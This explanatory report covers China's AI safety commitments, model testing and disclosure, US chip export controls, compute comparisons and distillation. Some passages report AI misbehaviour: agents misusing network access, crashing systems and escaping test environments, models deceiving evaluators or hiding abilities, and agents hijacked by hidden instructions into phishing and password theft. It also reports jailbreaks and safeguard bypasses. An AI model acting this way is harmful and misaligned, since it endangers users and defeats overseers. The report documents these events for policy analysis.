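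In June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave a full day of its annual conference to the risks of artificial general intelligence, the first time a leading Chinese AI conference had done so. In October Zhang and Andrew Yao, the only Turing Award winner in China, joined the Western scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in convening the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, at Ditchley Park in England. The participants said that AI might threaten humanity's existence within decades. They wanted governments to do three things:

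- make developers register models above a certain level of capability
- require outside audits of safety and information security
- agree on red lines that would lead to an AI system being shut down if it crossed them

They also asked leading developers and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an article published around the same time, made a similar demand. Four of its 24 authors were Chinese: Yao, Zhang, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law.

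Others suggested lower figures. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI proposed that a fifth of researchers should work on safety, and Zhang, speaking for himself, suggested devoting 10% of capital to it. The payments company Ant Group claimed that nearly 20% of its large-model technical staff already worked on ethics, but outsiders could not check this.

The dialogue's participants met again in Beijing in March 2024 and agreed on five red lines for AI: replicating or improving itself without human approval, seeking power, helping develop weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu, signed the statement. Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, also signed, but only in a personal capacity.

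The same few names appear on most of these documents, so it is hard to tell how widely Chinese scientists shared the signatories' concern. However, several of the signatories advised the government.

The doubters mostly argued that falling behind was the greater danger. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, answered the March letter by saying that failing to develop AI would be the biggest safety problem. Yin Hejun, the science minister, later used a similar slogan, "development is the greatest security", in an essay that also called for better governance. Their argument was a weak reply to the letter because no Chinese model matched GPT-4 until May 2024, so a six-month pause above that level would have stopped American developers and left Chinese ones free to catch up. The argument was stronger against a long pause, which could have kept China permanently behind.

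Suspicion of American motives is still common. In September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace their work on frontier AI, the state-run *China Daily* described the idea as a "self-serving bid for profit". Kendra Schaefer, an analyst interviewed in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks Beijing takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem.

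The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety, such as keeping control of an AI system, and security, such as protecting it from hackers or keeping forbidden content off the internet. So a government plan to strengthen AI *anquan* may have nothing to do with frontier risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Western researchers often overlook the difference between these meanings. The project, which studies Chinese official language, is sceptical of Beijing's claims about AI safety.

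### What Beijing promised abroad

President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum on China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. It was China's most comprehensive statement yet on international AI policy. Much of it concerned national sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI and a bigger role for developing countries. It also called for developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", for tests based on levels of risk, and for cooperation to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing AI. China wanted any new international body for AI to come out of talks at the United Nations.

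Two weeks later, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Alibaba, Tencent, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia also sent people. China, 27 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, promising an international network of research on frontier AI safety and a continuing global dialogue.

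Neither document created obligations for Chinese companies. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release. Neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company was part of that agreement.

China did keep its promise to continue talking. In March 2024 it was one of more than 120 countries that co-sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the United States had proposed. In May it issued a joint statement on AI with France. Concordia found no new binding Chinese rules on frontier AI in the six months after the Bletchley summit.

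### The commitments of 2024

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily agreed to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Each framework would set thresholds at which severe risks became intolerable and explain how the company would keep its models below them. The companies also promised not to develop or release any model they couldn't keep below those thresholds.

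Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed the clearest promise of any major Chinese developer in these years but did not carry out the part that outsiders could check. It had still not published a framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a separate set of safety commitments under the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a government-backed association. They promised to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and support research on frontier safety. These commitments covered far more of the industry than the Seoul commitments had. But the companies did not promise to stop work at a particular level of danger, so it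 is hard to say what would count as breaking the commitments.

The alliance had been slowly moving towards frontier risks. In October 2023 it had announced a project called "Deep Alignment", on aligning AI with human values. Its first safety benchmark mainly covered content and data, but also tested whether models showed "anti-humanity tendencies" or appealed for their own rights.

### The safety association and the Shanghai framework

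After the Bletchley summit, Britain and the United States set up government institutes to test advanced models. In February 2025, alongside the Paris summit, China launched what it described as its own version, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which is a network of existing bodies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory among the founding members.

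*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews, traced the association to a small group of Chinese scientists who were already worried about AI safety in the late 2010s. The association's leading figures are Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and the former vice-foreign minister Fu Ying. The three researchers found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions. It did not seem set up to test Chinese models, although some of its members already did so separately. The researchers thought the government supported the association mostly to get a seat in those discussions.

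One member, Shanghai AI Laboratory, did start testing for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast with Concordia's chief executive, presents as China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose AI. It draws two lines for each risk. The yellow line is an early warning and the red line marks an intolerable danger. They produce three zones:

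| Zone | What the developer should do |
| --- | --- |
| Green | Release the model normally and keep monitoring it |
| Yellow | Strengthen the safeguards and restrict release |
| Red | Suspend development, release or both |

The laboratory then tested recent models from several countries in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the testers could not rule out the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Concordia had found that tests of this kind were missing in 2023.

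The framework doesn't bind any company. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research centre, has much less to lose commercially by following such a framework than Alibaba or DeepSeek. The laboratory may have more influence through official standards. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a TC260 working group on AI safety set up in 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

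Government documents have also become more specific. In September 2026 TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists risks such as models deceiving evaluators, hiding their abilities and taking system permissions without authorisation. The framework sets no mandatory duties based on what a model can do.

### What Concordia's monitoring found

Concordia began publishing its own test results in late 2025. Its monitoring platform covers models from 15 American and Chinese developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia gives each model a capability score and a safety score in each area, then combines the two into a risk index. A model that answers questions about viruses accurately and rarely refuses dangerous ones gets a high biological risk index.

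The highest risk index so far rose in a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia's summary of the first report. Models that reason at length before answering were far more capable than other models but no safer.

Risk varied among companies within each country. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas. The risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early in the year and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. Tencent's Hunyuan models became much riskier in biology, and Grok, from the American company xAI, became much riskier on loss of control. Only the GPT and Claude families always scored above 80 out of 100 in a test using 31 kinds of jailbreak, which are tricks for getting a model to answer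 questions it should refuse.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety on loss of control had stagnated. In August it said that the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, which may account for some of the increase.

Concordia also released the fourth edition of its survey of China that July. By then it had helped write the Shanghai framework and was testing companies in an industry it also advises. Its results are useful because it tests American and Chinese models in the same way. But the low scores for Chinese models are more persuasive than the improvements, because the improvements support Concordia's argument that engagement works.

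### What companies still don't publish

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis reported on 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 of them (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those 31 had one by launch. SemiAnalysis found no major Chinese developer that had published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks for a frontier text model.

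Those percentages probably make the companies look worse than they are, because minor releases count as much as flagship models. SemiAnalysis also gave no equivalent figures for American companies, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety reports for some of their major models. Companies may also have run tests without publishing them. But outsiders can't rely on tests they can't see, and the finding about flagship models is close to what Concordia reported in 2023.

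Chinese companies are also less open about incidents. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* examined what their technical papers disclosed about AI agents misbehaving. The papers described agents that misused network access they already had and sometimes crashed internal systems. None described an agent escaping from a properly secured test environment or attacking another organisation, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. Such incidents may not have happened in China, or companies may not have admitted them.

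Chinese rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. They also restrict how companies disclose software flaws. Z.ai posted a list of vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, which it said were already public, but later took the list down and said that future findings would go through state databases. Colville notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law requiring public disclosure either. He works for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that gets much of its money from the Australian government and is generally critical of Beijing.

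There were some signs of change in autumn 2026. According to Concordia AI, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a new safety department, and Moonshot restricted the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. That summer, an industry-ministry think tank had also invited Chinese developers to have their models tested, offering certificates and published results in return. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that testing was voluntary, so a developer expecting a bad result could stay away.

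### How Chinese and American companies compare

The Future of Life Institute published the broadest comparison in July 2026. It gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence came from public documents, benchmark results and a questionnaire, which Z.ai answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Seven experts graded each company from A to F, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

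| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | F |

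Mistral, the only European company, came last with 0.33.

The Chinese companies did best in the current harms category, which covers performance on standard safety benchmarks, watermarking and privacy. Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta and xAI in that category. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability tests and outside checks. Chinese companies seem to have done most where the regulator expects something of them. Reviewers for the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), praised practices that Chinese rules require, such as labelling AI content. The 2026 reviewers gave Chinese rules much of the credit for Z.ai's and Alibaba's grades, and described leaving long-term safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

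Part of the American companies' lead consists of published promises, some of which have become weaker. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. All the companies received poor grades for planning against existential risks, including a D+ for Anthropic and OpenAI and an F for all three Chinese companies.

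The institute campaigns on AI risk and organised the pause letter of 2023. Its index gives companies credit for supporting its 2025 statement on superintelligence and for answering its questionnaire, so a company that disagrees with the institute can lose marks. The seven panel members included Zeng Yi, and none worked for a company in the index. They weighed the evidence at their own discretion and kept their individual grades confidential. The method favours companies that publish a lot in English, but that bias would have to be very large to explain why Anthropic scored three times as high as Z.ai.

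### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, published a more direct comparison of three DeepSeek models and several American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the hidden instructions as those running on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

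CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls and promotes American AI exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI ran the downloaded models on its own computers, so its tests left out any extra filters on DeepSeek's website. That is a fair test of an open-weight model, since anyone can run it without those filters, but it is a less reliable guide to the chatbot most people use.

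According to China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, DeepSeek's own technical papers include a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. The project's staff also got instructions for making anthrax and fentanyl from DeepSeek's website, where the filters were presumably working, though they tested it informally and gave no success rate. In July 2026, ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had got past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards just by asking again.

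It is therefore well established that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak, and the evidence does not depend on trusting the US government. But CAISI's comparison does not represent Chinese and American models in general, because it set DeepSeek against models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose safeguards were also the best in Concordia's tests. Comparing Alibaba's models with xAI's would have produced very different results.

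## Did the chip restrictions slow Chinese development?

Nobody can observe how Chinese developers would have done without the restrictions, so a small gap doesn't show whether the restrictions worked. Chinese companies may have stayed about six months behind because chips matter less than US officials thought, or they might have caught up by now if they could have bought all the chips they wanted. The restrictions have almost certainly left them with much less computing power, which has probably delayed them by months rather than years so far. The clearest signs of a slowdown date from November 2026, and many of those are still forecasts.

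The restrictions can slow Chinese AI training by leaving developers with fewer and weaker chips. They also give developers a reason to find methods that need fewer chips, which recovers part of the loss, and give Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, which could eventually end the shortage. Engineers can find more efficient methods within months and a stockpile of chips lasts a year or two, but a chip industry takes many years to build.

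### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, many people, including Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, said the export controls had failed, according to 80,000 Hours. Much of the excitement was about a price of $6 million, which was for DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024. DeepSeek (2024) described that model in an unusually detailed technical report.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour), or about 54 days on the whole cluster. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours and fine-tuning took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

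According to the report, the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, because it is only a rental price multiplied by hours. At that rate, renting the same cluster for a full year would cost about $36 million, and V3's official training took less than two months. Experiments usually take most of an AI company's computing budget, so $5.6 million is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the final run but a very poor estimate of the cost of developing the model.

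Training compute is a better basis for comparison with GPT-4. A common approximation is:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads. For each token, the model uses each active parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but it sends each token to only a few of its parts, called experts, so only 37 billion are active at a time. It read 14.8 trillion tokens:

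6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI gives almost the same figure for V3, 3.4 × 10²⁴, and estimates 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, so V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's training compute. An updated version of V3 scored 136.5 on Epoch's index in March 2025, compared with 125.8 for the original GPT-4.

The GPU-hours are believable too, because they imply that each H800 averaged about 343 trillion useful operations a second. That is 35% of its advertised 16-bit speed, which is normal for a large training run.

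The comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's achievement because GPT-4 was 21 months older. If better algorithms halve the compute needed each year, a typical developer in December 2024 could have matched GPT-4 with about 30% of its compute. V3 used 16% and performed much better than GPT-4. DeepSeek was clearly ahead of the trend, but a large part of the saving was available to everyone by then.

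### Did the shortage make DeepSeek efficient?

V3's experts are spread across different servers, so the chips would otherwise have spent about as long exchanging data as calculating. DeepSeek wrote a schedule that sends two streams of work through the system in opposite directions, so the chips can calculate for one stream while data from the other is in transit. It also limited each token to four servers, because the network between servers carried 50 gigabytes per second, compared with 160 for the links inside them.

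Most of the arithmetic used 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed but causes larger rounding errors. In one test the error reached nearly 2%. The engineers reduced it by regularly moving the running totals to a more precise part of the chip. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

A company that cared about costs would probably have done much of this work without the restrictions. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, did list limited access to compute and capital among the reasons Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency. The evidence from V3 is mixed. DeepSeek's decision not to split layers across chips fits the H800's slower links, but most of the work addressed the network between servers, which Nvidia had not slowed. Using 8-bit numbers saves just as much money on an unrestricted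 H100.

DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more chips.

### Why V3 is weak evidence about the later rules

DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. V3 is therefore good evidence that the October 2022 rule did not stop a Chinese company from training a strong model. It provides little evidence about the effect of the October 2023 rule, which stopped new sales but did not affect chips already in Chinese data centres.

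Models from late 2025 are a better test because by then developers had gone two years without new legal supplies of such chips. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates, and those marked with an asterisk are speculative.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 21 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated) | DeepSeek | March 2025 | 3.4 | 136.5 |
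| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 500* | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 66* | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 15* | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 | 145.1 |

Kimi K2 Thinking used only about a quarter more compute than V3. Even Qwen3-Max, a much bigger model from a much richer company, seems to have used less compute than GPT-4 did two and a half years earlier. We would expect this if the 2023 rule had cut off the supply of training chips, but it isn't proof, because the companies may have chosen to build cheap models.

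Compute is also only a rough guide to a single model's quality. If the estimate for Grok 4 is right, xAI used about 120 times as much compute as Moonshot but scored only two points higher.

### How much computing power does China have?

80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. King (2026) reaches a similar estimate in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, projecting that the computing power China owns in 2026 will be less than 5% of the American total. Renting could increase China's computing power by over 60%. If China owns 5%, a 60% increase would bring it to 8%, leaving the United States with about 12.5 times as much.

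The agreement between the two shouldn't inspire much confidence. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims only that its figure is right to within an order of magnitude, mainly because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies rent or smuggle. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the Chinese total, which implies a total of around 2 million. But its estimate for smuggling runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and that uncertainty alone would put the total between 1.6 million and 2.9 million.

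The gap in production is much wider. Feith, in a Hudson Institute paper, cites estimates by the Institute for Progress that American companies would produce computing power equivalent to 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, or roughly 1% to 2% as much. So the United States produces about 50 times as much computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much to use. Chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent from abroad account for most of the difference.

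### How a sixteenfold difference can mean six months

Chinese developers have a sixteenth of the computing power of their American rivals, but they are not many years behind, because the compute behind the leading models has grown so quickly. Training compute doubled about every six months, quadrupling each year, and better algorithms doubled the value of each operation every year. Together, these raised effective compute about eightfold a year. At this rate, American developers had a sixteenth of their present effective compute only 16 months ago.

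Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that compute alone would put China 13 months behind, which is close to the actual lag. If both countries quadruple their chips every year, the ratio between them stays constant and China stays the same number of months behind, even though the difference in the number of chips keeps growing. So the steady lag since 2023 does not mean that chips have stopped mattering.

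Most estimates put the actual lag closer to six months than 13. This is partly because American companies need many of their chips to serve customers, so national totals exaggerate China's handicap. ChatGPT has more than twice as many users each week as ByteDance's chatbot has in a month. But individual Chinese developers still have far fewer resources than their American rivals. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu did together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

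That essay examines whether a developer with a tenth of the compute could keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' models. A method narrows the gap only if it gives the developer with less compute a larger boost, because one that helps both sides equally leaves the tenfold difference unchanged.

Having fewer resources doesn't clearly make a company better at inventing algorithms. DeepSeek has produced several notable ones, and a company short of chips has more reason to take risks on unproven ideas. But testing ideas also takes compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

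Copying probably helps the followers more, because knowing that something works spares a developer many failed experiments. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and several other companies had their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as much.

Open weights help in a similar way, because a Chinese start-up can begin with a rival's model and study or adapt it. Even so, MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed the need for research. American companies can also study open Chinese models, but Chinese companies can't download the weights of GPT-5 or Claude.

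### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, is the one method that clearly helps followers more than leaders. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and any visible reasoning, and trains its own model to imitate them. The answers are far better training material than most web pages, and the stronger model's developer has already paid for the research.

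Distillation is common and often legitimate. DeepSeek used it openly to transfer reasoning skills from its own R1 models to V3, and the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, used it for Olmo 3. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) uses "adversarial distillation" to mean large-scale copying through unauthorised access, such as using false identities or evading a ban on users in certain countries. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so Chinese developers generally have to get around such a ban to use them.

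American allegations against Chinese AI labs have grown. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. After R1's release, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. OpenAI and Google published similar findings around the same time.

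By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges and had named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three months to Alibaba.

Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress depends on distillation. Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* in July that Kimi K3's gains came from its own changes to the model's architecture. But an unnamed source told Reuters in November that Moonshot had been distilling Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and, as those became harder to copy, had begun using Google's and Meta's. The Business Times published the Reuters report as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

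Moonshot's denial and the allegations could both be largely true, since a company can improve its architecture and also train on Claude's answers. The American figures come from company logs that outsiders can't check, and Anthropic has an interest in the dispute because it competes with these developers and campaigns for tighter export controls. But three American companies reported the same pattern, and the number of accounts is hard to explain as ordinary use. Large-scale distillation very likely took place, though how much it improved the models is much less certain.

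According to Epoch's essay, about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1's reasoning into smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Even the larger figure is less than 1% of V3's pre-training text, so distillation does not replace pre-training, the expensive part of training, but it could improve fine-tuning considerably. The student model also has to be fairly large. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its answers scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. Epoch guesses that distillation can make up for a several-fold shortage of compute but not a tenfold one.

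The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half the gap, which would be like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. As 80,000 Hours presents these numbers, distillation would explain the whole difference. Half of 13 months is six and a half, exactly the lag it reports, and a fourfold gain is two of the four doublings in a sixteenfold gap. Distillation's real share is probably smaller, because this leaves nothing to be explained by efficient engineering, published methods or the chips that American companies use to serve customers.

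### What changed in November 2026

The rule on renting chips took effect on 19 November and gave existing operators 90 days to get licences, so no developer has had time to plan and finish a major model under the new conditions. The evidence so far consists of company statements, reports from unnamed people and some changes in the rental market.

Tencent and Alibaba made their statements on calls with investors, whom they can't safely mislead. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on 18 November that both its rented and its own computing power were constrained. The next version of its Hunyuan model might take longer to release, TMTPost reported. But Tencent did not expect serious damage to its cloud revenue. It runs finished models mainly on Chinese chips and now needs a "surprisingly limited number" of them, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud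 revenue*. Tencent's capital spending rose from 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter to 81.4 billion in the third, so money was not the main problem.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was more optimistic about Chinese chips. He said the next generation of Qwen models was already training on chips from T-Head, Alibaba's semiconductor subsidiary, and that these chips would fully support very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027. Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026) quotes him as saying that domestic computing power was "developing faster than we expected". 香港01 reported that he said on the same call that the American rule would affect next year's products, that 2027 and 2028 might be China's two tightest years for computing power, and that Alibaba might lower its target of 20 gigawatts of data centres.

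Wu had a reason to praise T-Head, because nine days earlier Alibaba had announced plans to list it on the Hong Kong stock exchange. ITHome's *阿里巴巴 CEO 吴泳铭：千问已在平头哥芯片训练下一代模型* (2026) gives T-Head's total shipments so far as 560,000 AI chips, a respectable number that doesn't show how powerful the chips were. Wu's warning about a shortage is more convincing, since it could only hurt the share price.

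| Company | Reported by early December 2026 | Expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tencent | Constraints on both rented and owned computing power | A later release for the next Hunyuan model |
| Alibaba | Has begun training its next Qwen models on T-Head chips | A shortage through 2028 and possibly fewer data centres |
| Z.ai | Had not released GLM-5.5 in November as planned | Release in early 2027 or later |
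| Moonshot | Scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia | Kimi K4 around mid-2027, if it loses all overseas access |

The last two rows rely on unnamed sources. Z.ai's delay also began too early for the chip rule to be its main cause, and one of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on American safeguards against distillation. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, instead of GLM-5.5, which would have about three trillion. Z.ai claimed that a new design let GLM-5.4 perform like a model with two to three trillion parameters.

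Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. It expects the interval between releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it can no longer rent any chips abroad. But the rule still allows it to rent the equivalent of roughly 750 H100s without a licence. That would be enough to repeat V3's pre-training in about five months, though it isn't much for a company that needs to compete with the models of 2027.

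Bloomberg, cited by Tom's Hardware, reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. The *Financial Times* reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries. These reports suggest that the rule is already affecting chip supply, but they do not yet show that it has made any Chinese model worse.

Smaller developers have the most to lose. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai aren't profitable and have to keep releasing new models to attract investors, according to Hindustan Times. A delay that Tencent could absorb might prevent a start-up from raising its next round of funding. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combination of chip rules and distillation safeguards a short-term "total lockdown" in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. The founder of an education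 technology company told the same reporters that firms building applications had barely noticed the measures, because few of them train their own models.

### The case that controls work late but strongly

Supporters of the controls can argue that nobody has tested them properly until now, because each rule left Chinese companies another way to get American chips. The companies could buy H800s until October 2023 and H20s until April 2025, and could rent almost any chip until November 2026. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. If so, Chinese developers have stayed close to their American rivals largely with the help of the chips that the controls were meant to deny them.

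There is some evidence that enforcement works when governments attempt it. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other routes.

If the foreign supply ended, the ratio of the two countries' computing power would slowly rise from 16 towards 50, the ratio of their production. On the scale that equates a sixteenfold difference with 13 months, a fiftyfold difference is about 18 months. This estimate is very rough and ignores distillation and copying, but it shows why closing the remaining supply channels could matter more than the first four years of controls did.

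Chinese factories would struggle to make up the shortfall because of the restrictions on chipmaking machines and memory. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 use Chinese-made memory, according to 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei could fall further behind even if its output grows, because Nvidia's is growing so fast.

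The shortage may also put Chinese companies further behind over time, because with fewer chips they can run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, which leaves less money for the next model. American companies can also use their best models to speed up their own research, and the benefit depends on how many copies their chips can run.

Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the small gap between US and Chinese models to Chinese talent, loopholes and distillation. But if supporters put every Chinese success down to a loophole, no outcome can prove them wrong. They should say how far behind they expect Chinese models to fall once the main loopholes have closed, and by when.

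### The case that they build a Chinese chip industry

Opponents of the controls argue that Washington is forcing China to build chips it would rather have bought. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies had little reason to train on Huawei's chips, but now they have no choice. Alibaba is training on T-Head's chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei's. Each of these projects exposes faults, improves the software and gives the chipmaker money for its next design.

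Huawei's market share roughly doubled to a fifth between 2023 and 2025. UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Zhang Yi, head of the research firm iiMedia, expects the shift to domestic chips to become "irreversible" once Chinese chips and software work well together. If he is right, Nvidia would not regain its Chinese customers even if Washington lifted the restrictions, and the US government would lose most of its influence over Chinese AI.

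Chinese hardware is improving in the areas where it was weakest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes a Huawei system that links 384 processors. In it, Huawei replaced a standard chip connection, which was more than ten times slower than Nvidia's, with its own, which is still less than half as fast as Nvidia's. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, will read its memory at 4 terabytes per second, compared with about 20 for Nvidia's Rubin.

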